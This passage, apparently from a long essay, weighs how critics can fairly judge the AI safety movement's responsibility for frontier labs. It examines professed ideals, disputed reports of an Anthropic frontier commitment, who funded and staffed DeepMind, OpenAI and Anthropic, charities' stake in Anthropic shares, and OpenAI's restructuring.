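The comparison with climbers understates some people's responsibility and may overstate that of others. Someone who founded a lab or paid for its first years did more than add to damage that everyone was causing, and can answer for it individually. A researcher whose work made a lab's models safer without making them more capable may have done no damage at all. Safety researchers also know far more about one another than Fraser's climbers do. In *What just happened?*, Ngo says that people at the labs defended their work by saying someone else would do it anyway, when the likeliest "someone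 else" was often another safety-minded researcher relying on the same excuse. People who could have agreed with one another to act differently have less excuse than strangers. The natural remedy for collective damage is a rule that everyone keeps, and asking each researcher to be more consistent may do nothing to produce one.

The critic can also appeal to an ideal that nearly everyone in the field accepts, that catastrophic risk should go down. If the combined efforts of people in the field make it go up, each of them has a reason to want the pattern changed, whether or not the field is an agent. This argument is close to immanent critique, though it addresses the members individually. It doesn't settle whether any of them should resign, because a single resignation might change nothing.

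O'Connor, in *The Mechanics of Critique*, thinks Fraser was wrong to demand an agent. He argues that a critique of a social system draws its force from the practical interests of people who live within that system, and should not rely on the rules of practical rationality that govern agents. The critic's task is to describe the system in apt evaluative terms that help those people see it differently and act. On this view, one might call the relation between the movement and the labs reckless without supposing that the movement has a mind. That seems right, but people with different interests may disagree about which terms are apt. An investor could describe a set of hiring figures as "responsible" while a campaigner describes the same figures as "reckless", and the critic would need further arguments to choose between them.

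Ngo's own complaint is easier to bring against people, because it concerns whom they trusted. He blames the community's fear of publicly criticising the powerful and its habit of charitably treating other people's conduct as honest error. He says that for years it gave the benefit of the doubt to Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and to a lesser extent to Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. He wants individuals to demand honest public conversations about what happened, and to let people's willingness to have them guide whom they work for, fund and associate with. He doesn't propose a tribunal, since he thinks the field has no institution reliable enough to run one.

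The heterogeneity objection has little force against this complaint. A member who praised a lab in public and kept her doubts to herself did so regardless of what the pause campaigners were saying. But the critic has to show that she had grounds for doubt at the time. Someone who examined a lab closely and decided it deserved support may have judged badly, but that is different from being afraid to question it. Ngo also found a few people who criticised OpenAI publicly before ChatGPT, and they should not share the blame for other members' silence.

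### Unfair ways to choose the accused

Critics often make their case easier by inventing a composite opponent. They combine a pause campaigner's warning with a lab engineer's conduct and accuse "AI safety" of hypocrisy, although the campaigner has not built anything and the engineer may never have shared the campaigner's fears. Critics can avoid this by naming at least one person or organisation that both professed the ideal and did what they object to. If they can name one, such as a founder who warned of catastrophe and then started a lab, pointing to the field's diversity does not answer the charge.

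Defenders have a matching trick of saying "those were not really us", which is easy because the movement has no membership list. A lab can count as part of the movement when it publishes admirable safety research and as an ordinary technology company when it rushes out a product. The critic should test this excuse by looking at how people in the movement treated the lab before the trouble started. If they recommended its jobs to their students and cited its existence as a success for AI safety, they cannot disown it later without explaining what they got wrong.

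Leaving openly is different, because people who do so admit that they once belonged. The person who posted Tegmark's remarks, for example, no longer identifies as an effective altruist because of where effective altruism's money and influence went. Campaigners who opposed the labs from the beginning can truthfully say "those were not us".

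## Establishing which ideals were professed

Someone who admits that he belonged to the movement can still ask exactly what he signed up to. The critic should settle this before she examines his conduct, because once she knows what he did, she can usually find a sentence in his old writings that seems to forbid it, especially as people in AI safety have published so much. Even a single document can contain statements that bind its publisher in different ways. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), for example, forecasts the course of AI, describes the company's habits, states some of its aims and mentions commitments it intends to make later.

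### What a statement binds its author to

A promise gives its recipient a claim that the recipient can waive but the promiser cannot. If a lab promises an investor that it will delay a launch, the lab can't release itself from that promise by updating its website.

A policy is a rule that an organisation sets for itself and may later change. It binds the organisation while it is in force, and people who rely on it can reasonably expect to hear about any change. In 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models grow more capable. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change, grants that the company had technically reserved the right to do this, but calls the change a "gut punch" and concludes that only "statements of intent" remain. Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer,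 telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A critic who thinks this a poor reason should object to the decision to change the rule, because what the company does afterwards cannot breach a rule that is no longer in force. A policy becomes more like a promise when a company uses it to recruit staff or reassure investors, since the company has then invited those people to rely on it.

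A company that states an aim commits itself only to trying. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it aimed "to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". It could think hard about a demonstration, go ahead with it, and still have acted as it said it would. To show that a company betrayed an aim, a critic needs evidence that the company made no real effort to achieve it, or that the company kept doing things it knew would defeat the aim.

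People who make predictions owe us only honesty about what they expect, even when they are predicting their own conduct. In the same essay, Anthropic said it planned "in the near future" to commit itself to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards, so in March 2023 it had announced this commitment but not yet made it. Predictions are still useful to a critic as evidence of what people foresaw. Anthropic warned that rapid progress might trigger races in which companies deploy untrustworthy systems, so it cannot later claim that nobody foresaw such a race.

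A private assurance may amount to a promise, but the speaker owes it to the person who heard it, and everyone else has only that person's report. People tend to hear vague words as firmer when they are hopeful, and to remember them as firmer later. Even so, a speaker can do wrong without promising anything. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that if I carelessly or deliberately lead you to expect something, and have reason to think you will lose a lot by relying on it, I must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, and a warning would often be enough.

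CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, suggests judging how much weight a statement deserves by what its author would lose by going back on it. A company can tie its hands by making a commitment before an audience that would notice a retreat. It can also spend money at the outset, for instance on testing facilities, or take on later costs, such as continuing verification of its systems. Or it can pay up front for something that may eventually earn the money back, such as models that are easier to interpret. A company loses less by breaking a private assurance, because few people know about it. Such an assurance may be sincere, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do under pressure.

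Before the critic uses a text as a standard, she should find out who issued it and whether that person could speak for the people she is criticizing. She should also ask what the text would have forbidden, because nobody can violate a norm that permits everything. If the text's author withdrew it before the conduct being judged, the critic needs a different standard.

### Ideals the movement shared

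Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose work shaped much of the movement's thinking, proposed "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on existential risks (threats of extinction or permanent ruin). He advised slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect us from dangers posed by other technologies. In biotechnology, this means promoting vaccines and diagnostic tools while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he conjectured that unless technological effort more or less stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible. If he is right, we can't keep a dangerous technology away forever, but we may be able to choose which technologies arrive before it.

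Bostrom's paper did not commit the movement to his principle. The evidence that others adopted it comes from people like Ngo, but the plan Ngo attributes to the community in *What just happened?*, advancing alignment faster than capabilities, is weaker than what Bostrom asked for. A lab that doubled the speed of alignment research and sped up capabilities research by 50% would be following the plan Ngo describes, but it would also be speeding up the dangerous technology that Bostrom said to slow down. A critic who accuses the lab of betraying Bostrom's principle has to show that the lab accepted Bostrom's version.

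Ngo doubts that even the weaker version guided much of the work at MIRI. In a 2018 dialogue by MIRI's Yudkowsky, his fictional stand-in repeatedly warns against drawing direct links from the institute's research to its uses. Ngo also finds the plan hard to separate from neighbouring goals such as preventing an "overhang", which builds up when developers have put few resources into a system and could quickly add many more. This might cause a dangerously sudden jump in capabilities. Some people argued for fast progress now to leave less of it for later. Anyone who accepts that argument can justify speeding up almost anything as protection. The norm still excludes capabilities work that nobody can connect to safety, but this is much less than it appears to exclude.

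The Asilomar principles came from a conference that the Future of Life Institute held at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The organisers kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of the attendees supported. Under the one on race avoidance, teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, both signed the list, so a critic can hold each of them to it. Anthropic did not exist until 2021, so the critic would have to show separately that its founders accepted the principle.

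This principle is narrower than its name suggests. Two labs could race to release the stronger model and still comply with it, provided they had agreed on safety tests and both completed them. But it also calls for active cooperation, so a team that tested its own models thoroughly but never tried to reach any agreement with its rivals would not have followed it.

The same list includes benefit for all, the principle that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of "all humanity rather than one state or organization". Bostrom had proposed something similar in *Superintelligence*, and OpenAI's Charter makes benefit for all the company's mission. It is the most widely professed of these ideals and the hardest to apply, because it could mean that everyone gets a share of the wealth or only that humanity as a whole ends up better off.

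### When caution and benefit conflict

Anthropic says that it trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. Someone could have accused the company of betraying an ideal whether it waited or not. Waiting was cautious, but people who would have found Claude useful went without it for about a year. An immediate release would have benefited more people sooner, and it would also have given other developers more reason to hurry.

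Bostrom examined a much larger version of this conflict in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He calculated that if we care about the total number of good lives over all of time, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. But if we care mainly about people alive now, a long delay is very bad, because they will die before the benefits arrive. So two people can sincerely profess "benefit for all" and disagree about almost any pause.

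The ideals also conflict over openness. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, lets anyone use and adapt the model without permission, but it also lets them remove the safeguards.

A critic who ignores these conflicts can fault a lab whatever it does, accusing it of hoarding the benefits when it withholds a model and of recklessness when it releases one. To be fair, she has to find out how the lab said it would rank the two ideals, and she may find that it never did. In 2023 Anthropic described a related conflict within the ideal of caution. It said it must make "every effort" to avoid safety research speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but also that too much caution would leave careful researchers working only on systems far behind the frontier. It called this "a balancing act" and gave no rule for striking the balance. The critic can object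 to that vagueness, but she will find it hard to show that any particular launch got the balance wrong by the company's own standards.

### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said that Opus, its largest version, "outperforms its peers on most of the common evaluation benchmarks". The company wrote of pushing "the boundaries of AI capabilities" and hypothesized that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes. In *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, a LessWrong discussion of the launch, several people objected that they had understood the company would not push those boundaries.

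They had some basis for this in what Anthropic had published. A year earlier, the company had written that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not wish to speed up progress in capabilities. It had also explained that it began deploying Claude only once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. These statements suggest a company that lets others go first, but they don't commit it to doing so, because "generally" allows exceptions and the explanation about Claude describes a past decision. That decision was a costly signal in CSET's terms, since the company presumably gave up revenue, but it is evidence of Anthropic's priorities in 2022 and did not bind the company in 2024. One of the company's critics in the discussion acknowledged that, as far as they knew, Anthropic had never publicly said it wouldn't push the frontier, though they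 thought it had strongly implied this.

The private reports are more specific. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested early in Anthropic, reportedly came away from talking to Dario Amodei believing that the company had a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". That wording comes from *Anthropic AI made the right call*, another LessWrong discussion. The pseudonymous writer Gwern then described a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. Gwern understood from it that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for someone else to raise the standard before catching up. He thought the releases of the first two versions of Claude fitted this policy.

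These accounts agree in substance, and neither man seems to have wanted to damage the company. They are not fully independent, because Gwern gave his after seeing Moskovitz's. Nobody has produced Amodei's exact words, and the wording matters because Gwern described a policy, which the company could have changed, while Moskovitz described a commitment, which it could not have dropped without telling him.

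Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, recalled looking into the company's strategy before he joined and never getting the impression that it would refuse to advance the state of the art. He understood that it would think carefully about when to release models and would advance capabilities for the sake of safety. He had heard the rumour only once, from an outsider who had heard it from another outsider, and he attributed it to honest miscommunication. Someone replied that another employee had called the belief widespread in 2022, and privately sent him that employee's words. Hubinger answered that the employee was referring to general thoughts about strategy, which were "not commitments". His testimony is good evidence that Anthropic did not tell everyone it would stay behind the frontier, but it can't establish what Amodei told Moskovitz, and Hubinger was not speaking for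 the company.

Others pointed to a leaked pitch to investors, in which Anthropic said that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Some argued that if Amodei was telling investors this while telling Moskovitz that he would not take the lead, he was deceiving either them or Moskovitz. Gwern disagreed, arguing that a company could train an excellent model, hold it back, and still be so far ahead that newcomers would give up. His critics found it hard to believe that anyone would invest billions in a company that had bound itself never to sell a better product than its main competitor. Their objection is a strong reason to doubt that Anthropic would have kept such a commitment for long, but a weaker reason to doubt that Amodei made one, especially in 2022, before ChatGPT made it so expensive to hold a model back.

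It is also unclear whether Claude 3 broke the commitment as Moskovitz reported it. Anthropic mostly compared Opus with the original GPT-4, which was a year old. A newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, beat Opus on every benchmark where both had scores, and Anthropic mentioned in a footnote that engineers had reported higher results for Turbo. So the launch may not have advanced the frontier "meaningfully". One participant thought the company should answer for its marketing anyway, because critics cannot hold it to anything if they cannot use its public statements as evidence. Another was inclined to dismiss the marketing as the usual exaggeration. The first view seems better here, because the point of staying behind was to avoid provoking rivals, and a claim to be ahead may provoke them as much as a real lead. Later Claude models did lead public rankings, so anyone who still defends Anthropic has to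 argue that it never made the commitment or that the commitment had lapsed.

Some defenders argued that the earlier stance had lapsed. They said the RSP, which Anthropic first published in September 2023, made clear that the company would scale up as fast as it could put adequate safeguards in place. A critic replied that the policy never mentioned replacing an earlier stance. People who believed in that stance had read the RSP as applying to a company that would remain at or behind the frontier. If Amodei did make Moskovitz a promise, a general policy could not have cancelled it.

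On this evidence, a critic can say that Anthropic professed to aim for restraint at the frontier, and that at least two well-placed people understood Amodei to have described a firmer commitment. Nobody in either discussion found a public promise never to push the frontier, so a critic cannot claim that Anthropic made one.

Her better complaint does not depend on a promise. Safety-minded engineers are more likely to join a company that they believe is not racing, so the belief was useful to Anthropic. If its leaders knew that people were relying on a false impression, Scanlon's principle required them to correct it. We don't know whether they knew before March 2024. After that the dispute was public, and participants complained that the company still had not clarified its position. Anthropic could have told prospective employees plainly that it had dropped such a policy or had never had one.

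## Recording who founded, funded and staffed the labs

What Amodei told Moskovitz matters partly because Moskovitz invested his own money in Anthropic. The charge against the AI safety movement concerns such links as well as broken ideals. Many of the links are on the public record, so we can often establish that someone made an investment, took a job or introduced two people. It is much harder to show that a lab would have behaved differently without those links.

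### DeepMind

Shane Legg was thinking about the dangers of AI before he co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in London in 2010. On Halloween 2009 he spoke about machine superintelligence to about 50 people at Birkbeck College. Wood (2009) recorded in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* that Legg's last slide set out a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s.

In a blog post from the same year, quoted in *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, Legg disagreed with the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. As he understood it, the institute thought building AGI was so dangerous that only a centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct system, had any chance of being safe. Legg thought relying on a single project meant "almost certain failure". He proposed "a kind of AGI VC company" that, like a venture capital firm, would back several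 promising teams and drop the ones that made no progress. Meanwhile, researchers would develop general ideas about safety. When one team started to make serious progress, everyone would concentrate on making its design as safe as possible.

So Legg did not accept that safety had to be solved first, and a critic can't accuse him of abandoning that rule. But he did accept that AI was dangerous. In 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old, he gave an interview on LessWrong. TIME reports that he put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50%. In the same interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and worried that companies or governments might start an arms race if they secretly panicked.

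The movement also helped DeepMind find an investor. According to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, Legg and Hassabis went to America to look for seed money and attended the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute had helped start. Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, and Thiel invested. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who became one of the largest donors to AI safety, was another early investor.

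Thiel had given money to Yudkowsky's institute, but he doesn't seem to have backed DeepMind out of fear of AI. Another *Book review* of Mallaby's history, on LessWrong, says Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because it was contrarian. By late 2012 he had stopped because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream for him. The company gradually ran short of money, and Hassabis sold it to Google in 2014. He was unenthusiastic about joining Google, but he disliked spending so much time on fundraising. The movement's contacts helped DeepMind get started, but its early backers did not keep it independent.

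### OpenAI

Google's purchase of DeepMind gave Elon Musk and Sam Altman a reason to start a rival. Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, had called AI our biggest existential threat in 2014, and in January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for safety research. The next month Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In a May email to Musk that later came out in court, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They and several others announced OpenAI as a non-profit that December.

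Neither man came from the rationalist or effective altruist communities, so they are less clearly members of the movement than Legg's friends at the Singularity Institute were. They had encountered the movement's arguments and gave similar ones for founding OpenAI, but we don't know how much those arguments motivated them compared with ambition or dislike of Google.

The movement's largest direct contribution to OpenAI was a $30 million grant, in three equal yearly payments, from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains that OpenAI first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead. OpenAI could therefore spend the money on any of its work, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the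 art. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and oversaw its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on what the money would buy.

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant made up somewhat over a fifth of all donations to the OpenAI non-profit, based on OpenAI's later statement that it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. The founding donors had announced commitments of $1 billion but gave far less. OpenAI spent about $11 million in 2016, so the grant, at $10 million a year, would have paid for most of an organisation of that size. OpenAI had already been running for more than a year by then, and Open Philanthropy said at the time that OpenAI had significant revenue from other sources. The whole grant equalled 3% of the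 $1 billion that Microsoft invested in 2019.

An anonymous commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, also denied that OpenAI had needed the grant. In this account, Altman would love Open Philanthropy to join in, but "no worries if not", and he was not selling a board seat to avoid a worse deal elsewhere. The commenter said that Karnofsky had encouraged the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it was hard to tell what difference any one director had made. In an interview quoted in *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, Karnofsky said that the board seat had allowed Open Philanthropy to help with governance "at a crucial early time". This describes an opportunity without showing what he achieved with it.

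Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was bigger than all its other AI safety grants combined. Later that year, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* recorded an award to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what OpenAI received. Hoffman argued that if the money was not meaningful to OpenAI, the lab must have been getting something else, which he thought was "buy-in" for its claim to be a safety project. His premise is doubtful, because $10 million a year was a lot for a lab that had recently spent $11 million, so OpenAI may have wanted both the money and the endorsement.

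Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These were conflicts of interest, and a critic may reasonably doubt that anyone in Karnofsky's position could assess OpenAI impartially, but they don't prove that he recommended the grant as a favour.

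### Anthropic

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research and Daniela Amodei its vice-president of safety and policy before they left to found Anthropic. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* reported that at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders had worked at OpenAI, and they told Vox for *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* that they left to build a safety-first company from the ground up.

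When Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, it listed its team's earlier research. The list included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and work on learning from human preferences, which led to RLHF. It also included GPT-3 and scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers add data and computing power. Some of the same people had worked on both safety and capabilities, so a critic can accuse them individually.

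That round raised $124 million in May 2021. Tallinn led it, and the other investors included Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (a funder with ties to effective altruism), the businessman James McClave and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Anthropic did not say how much each invested. But this was the first funding it had announced, and people who wanted to reduce AI risk were prominent among the investors. They therefore helped pay for the company's start, which Open Philanthropy had not done for OpenAI. Tallinn maintains that Anthropic could easily have raised as much from venture capitalists.

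Sam Bankman-Fried led the next round, of $580 million, in 2022. He ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, presented himself as an effective altruist and promised to give away most of his fortune. FTX bought about $500 million of shares, or roughly 71% of the $704 million that Anthropic had announced across the two rounds. No other investor with ties to the movement invested nearly as much, but FTX's shares carried no voting rights. FTX collapsed in November 2022, a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and in 2024 the exchange's administrators sold the stake for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors.

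In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, more than five times what the company had raised in those first two rounds. After that, the movement's investors could no longer have held Anthropic back by withholding money. A critic who argues that they could have stopped the company, or made it promise more, should therefore focus on 2021 and 2022.

### Staff

80,000 Hours, a charity that grew out of effective altruism, advises people on how to do good with their careers and runs a job board that has listed jobs at frontier labs. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps to run LessWrong, argued that 80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board because the company had behaved too badly to deserve the help. Conor Barnes, who managed the job board, replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI, but that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer. 80,000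 Hours still listed OpenAI roles that he thought could contribute to safety or security.

They disagreed partly about how readers would interpret a listing. A graduate who sees a lab on a list of high-impact jobs may well take that as a recommendation, despite any disclaimer. Safety jobs are also hard to identify, because work such as RLHF improves the product too. The listings show that 80,000 Hours helped the labs recruit, but not how many people took those jobs because of the board or what they went on to do.

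There are better figures for MATS, a programme in Berkeley that trains alignment researchers. In 2025 it looked up its former participants and reported that about 80% were still working on AI safety and about 10% on capabilities. Of those in safety, roughly a quarter worked for companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and about a third for non-profits. The rest were mostly independent researchers or academics.

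A substantial minority of the graduates end up at the labs or similar companies, but these numbers don't support the claim that safety training is mainly a recruitment scheme for the labs. MATS also had an interest in the result and decided for itself which jobs counted as safety. A lab researcher working on a method that makes models both safer and more useful counts towards the 80%, so the 10% figure may understate how many graduates have contributed to capabilities.

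At Anthropic, the links are most visible among senior staff. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Karnofsky, now married to Daniela Amodei, works there too. Dario Amodei and another co-founder, Jack Clark, have signed a public pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. A third co-founder, Ben Mann, wrote a 2019 blog post called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". The Amodeis have since distanced themselves from effective altruism.

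The evidence about ordinary employees is thinner. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026. That was more than twice as many as came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. But The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* put Anthropic's workforce at more than 800 in 2025, so 30 people would have been less than 4% of it even then. Plenty of employees may share the movement's worries without going to its conferences. Anthropic has unusually strong ties to effective altruism for a frontier lab and looks for recruits in the movement, but that doesn't mean the movement supplied most of its staff.

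### What Anthropic's shares now mean for safety charities

Anthropic took money from the movement for its first two years, and its shareholders now look likely to become one of the movement's main sources of money. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. According to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*, he added that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match those donations.

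The sums have grown quickly. In February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and Transformer estimated that the founders' pledges totalled about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had ever given away. Anthropic went public on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* put the founders' pledges at $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to give 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the IPO valuation, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

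Charities can't spend any of this until the owners sell or donate their shares. KSL reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of theirs until next spring. *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reports that the founders' pledges are voluntary and can be revoked, and that the shares fell below the offer price within a week. If the valuation dropped from $1.5 trillion to $1 trillion, the founders' pledges would lose about $37 billion in value, nearly as much as they were worth in February.

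Not all of the money will go to AI safety. Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* describes charities in several fields talking to potential donors at AI companies and preparing for an influx of cash. Nobody has published how much the founders or employees intend to spend on AI.

Even so, people began changing their plans before the money arrived. Transformer reports that Jeff Kaufman, who works on biosecurity, reasoned in December 2025 that if large donations were about to reach the charities he cared about, his own money would do more good now than later. Sam Anschell of Coefficient Giving advised organisations to expect more press attention and to start investing in "high-integrity conduct".

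Some safety organisations already depended on people who held Anthropic shares. Moskovitz is Coefficient Giving's biggest funder, and Tallinn has said his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. Transformer disclosed in its article about Anthropic's money that it gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving.

The company has also given money directly. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported a donation to Public First, a group that backs congressional candidates who want safety rules for AI. Public First's main opponent, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million on candidates who favour lighter regulation.

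All this gives many safety charities a financial interest in Anthropic's success. A charity that campaigned successfully for a halt to frontier development would probably wipe out much of its donors' wealth. Wei Dai, a cryptographer and early contributor to LessWrong, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly because he didn't want to become biased in its favour.

The charities' financial interest in Anthropic doesn't by itself show that they will go easy on the company. The donation to Public First doesn't settle the question, because safety rules would constrain Anthropic but might also suit it better than its rivals. Better evidence would come from comparing what charities said about the company before and after its shareholders began funding them, and from checking whether groups without such funding became more critical over the same period. Even a clear difference might not show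 influence, since donors tend to choose charities that already agree with them. And as Ngo's downvote showed, people in the movement were already reluctant to offend a lab when they had much less money at stake.

OpenAI is in the same position as Anthropic. In November 2025 it let current and former staff donate shares to charity, about 18 months later than they had expected, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025). The delay frustrated employees who wanted to give, and any charity counting on their donations had to wait until OpenAI allowed them.

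## Checking OpenAI against its founding promises

OpenAI's staff have shares to donate only because the company gave up its original form, a non-profit with no shareholders. When it launched in December 2015, its stated goal was to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). It made more specific commitments in its 2018 Charter and in a 2023 pledge of computing power. Some of these promises bound the company much more tightly than others, though critics often treat them all as one promise that OpenAI broke.

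### Freedom from financial return

OpenAI's founders thought that researchers without financial obligations could concentrate better on doing good. They expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion that donors had promised over the next few years. In their founding statement, they expressed an aim and described how they had set up the organisation, but they did not promise that the set-up would never change. Still, donors such as Musk and Open Philanthropy had some reason to expect OpenAI to remain a non-profit.

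In 2019 OpenAI created a company, controlled by its non-profit, that could take investors' money and pay them a return up to a fixed cap. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, explains why. The founders had expected donations to be enough, but found that progress depended mainly on computing power. GPT-3, from 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 two years earlier. OpenAI argued that without far more capital than any charity could raise, it would have fallen behind for-profit companies with no commitment to safe AI.

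This is a serious reply, because all of OpenAI's donors together gave far less than Microsoft invested in 2019 alone. OpenAI also says in its letter that GPT-3 cost billions to develop, which is hard to reconcile with what it had raised by 2020, but the argument doesn't need that figure. The Charter also supports the reply, since OpenAI wrote there in 2018 that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" and expected to need substantial resources.

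The reply assumes that OpenAI had to build the most advanced systems itself. But under the same Charter, OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. A smaller institute might have attempted that on a charitable budget, though OpenAI thought policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

OpenAI therefore gave up its freedom from financial return, but it did so openly. It announced the new company, reported it to California, and warned investors that the mission came before profit and that there might never be any profit. But Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that the mission statement in the non-profit's tax filings kept the phrase about financial return until the filing for 2024, five years after OpenAI had created a company to seek investors.

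In its 2024 filing, OpenAI states its mission in one sentence, as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Gioino (2026) emphasises in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI removed the word "safely". But the new sentence repeats the mission in the 2018 Charter, which did not include the word either, and the Charter deals with safety separately. The removal therefore proves less than it seems to.

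Another missing "safely" could mislead a critic more. In its 2015 press release, reprinted in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), OpenAI said it wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's website a day later. The version now on the website ends at "as possible". A critic who relied on the current version could accuse OpenAI of breaking its word whenever it withheld a model for safety reasons, which the original wording allowed.

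### The attempt to end non-profit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to move control of its business from the non-profit to a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. The non-profit would own shares in the PBC and pay for charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

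Opponents of the plan appealed to OpenAI's own mission. In April 2025 a group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. That month the Not For Private Gain campaign, whose organisers include the former OpenAI employee Page Hedley, sent an open letter to Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware charity, who in this case are "all of humanity". The campaign could therefore ask an official with legal power to hold OpenAI to this very broad ideal.

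Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) sets out the main complaint, that OpenAI had created its commercial arm to pay for the mission but was now treating commercial success as an end in itself. OpenAI replied that some of its critics, especially Musk, would profit if it failed. That may be true of Musk, but it doesn't answer the complaint.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control after all. In a letter to Bonta later that month, it quoted former employees who had called the non-profit's control a "fundamental safeguard". OpenAI had proposed to end that control five months before the letter. In October the two attorneys general conditionally agreed not to object to a revised plan. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, which controls a PBC called OpenAI Group. The table follows Not For Private Gain's comparison of the arrangements.

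| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Non-profit's control | Management of the whole business | None | Appoints directors and has approval rights over safety and security |
| Non-profit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No separate right |
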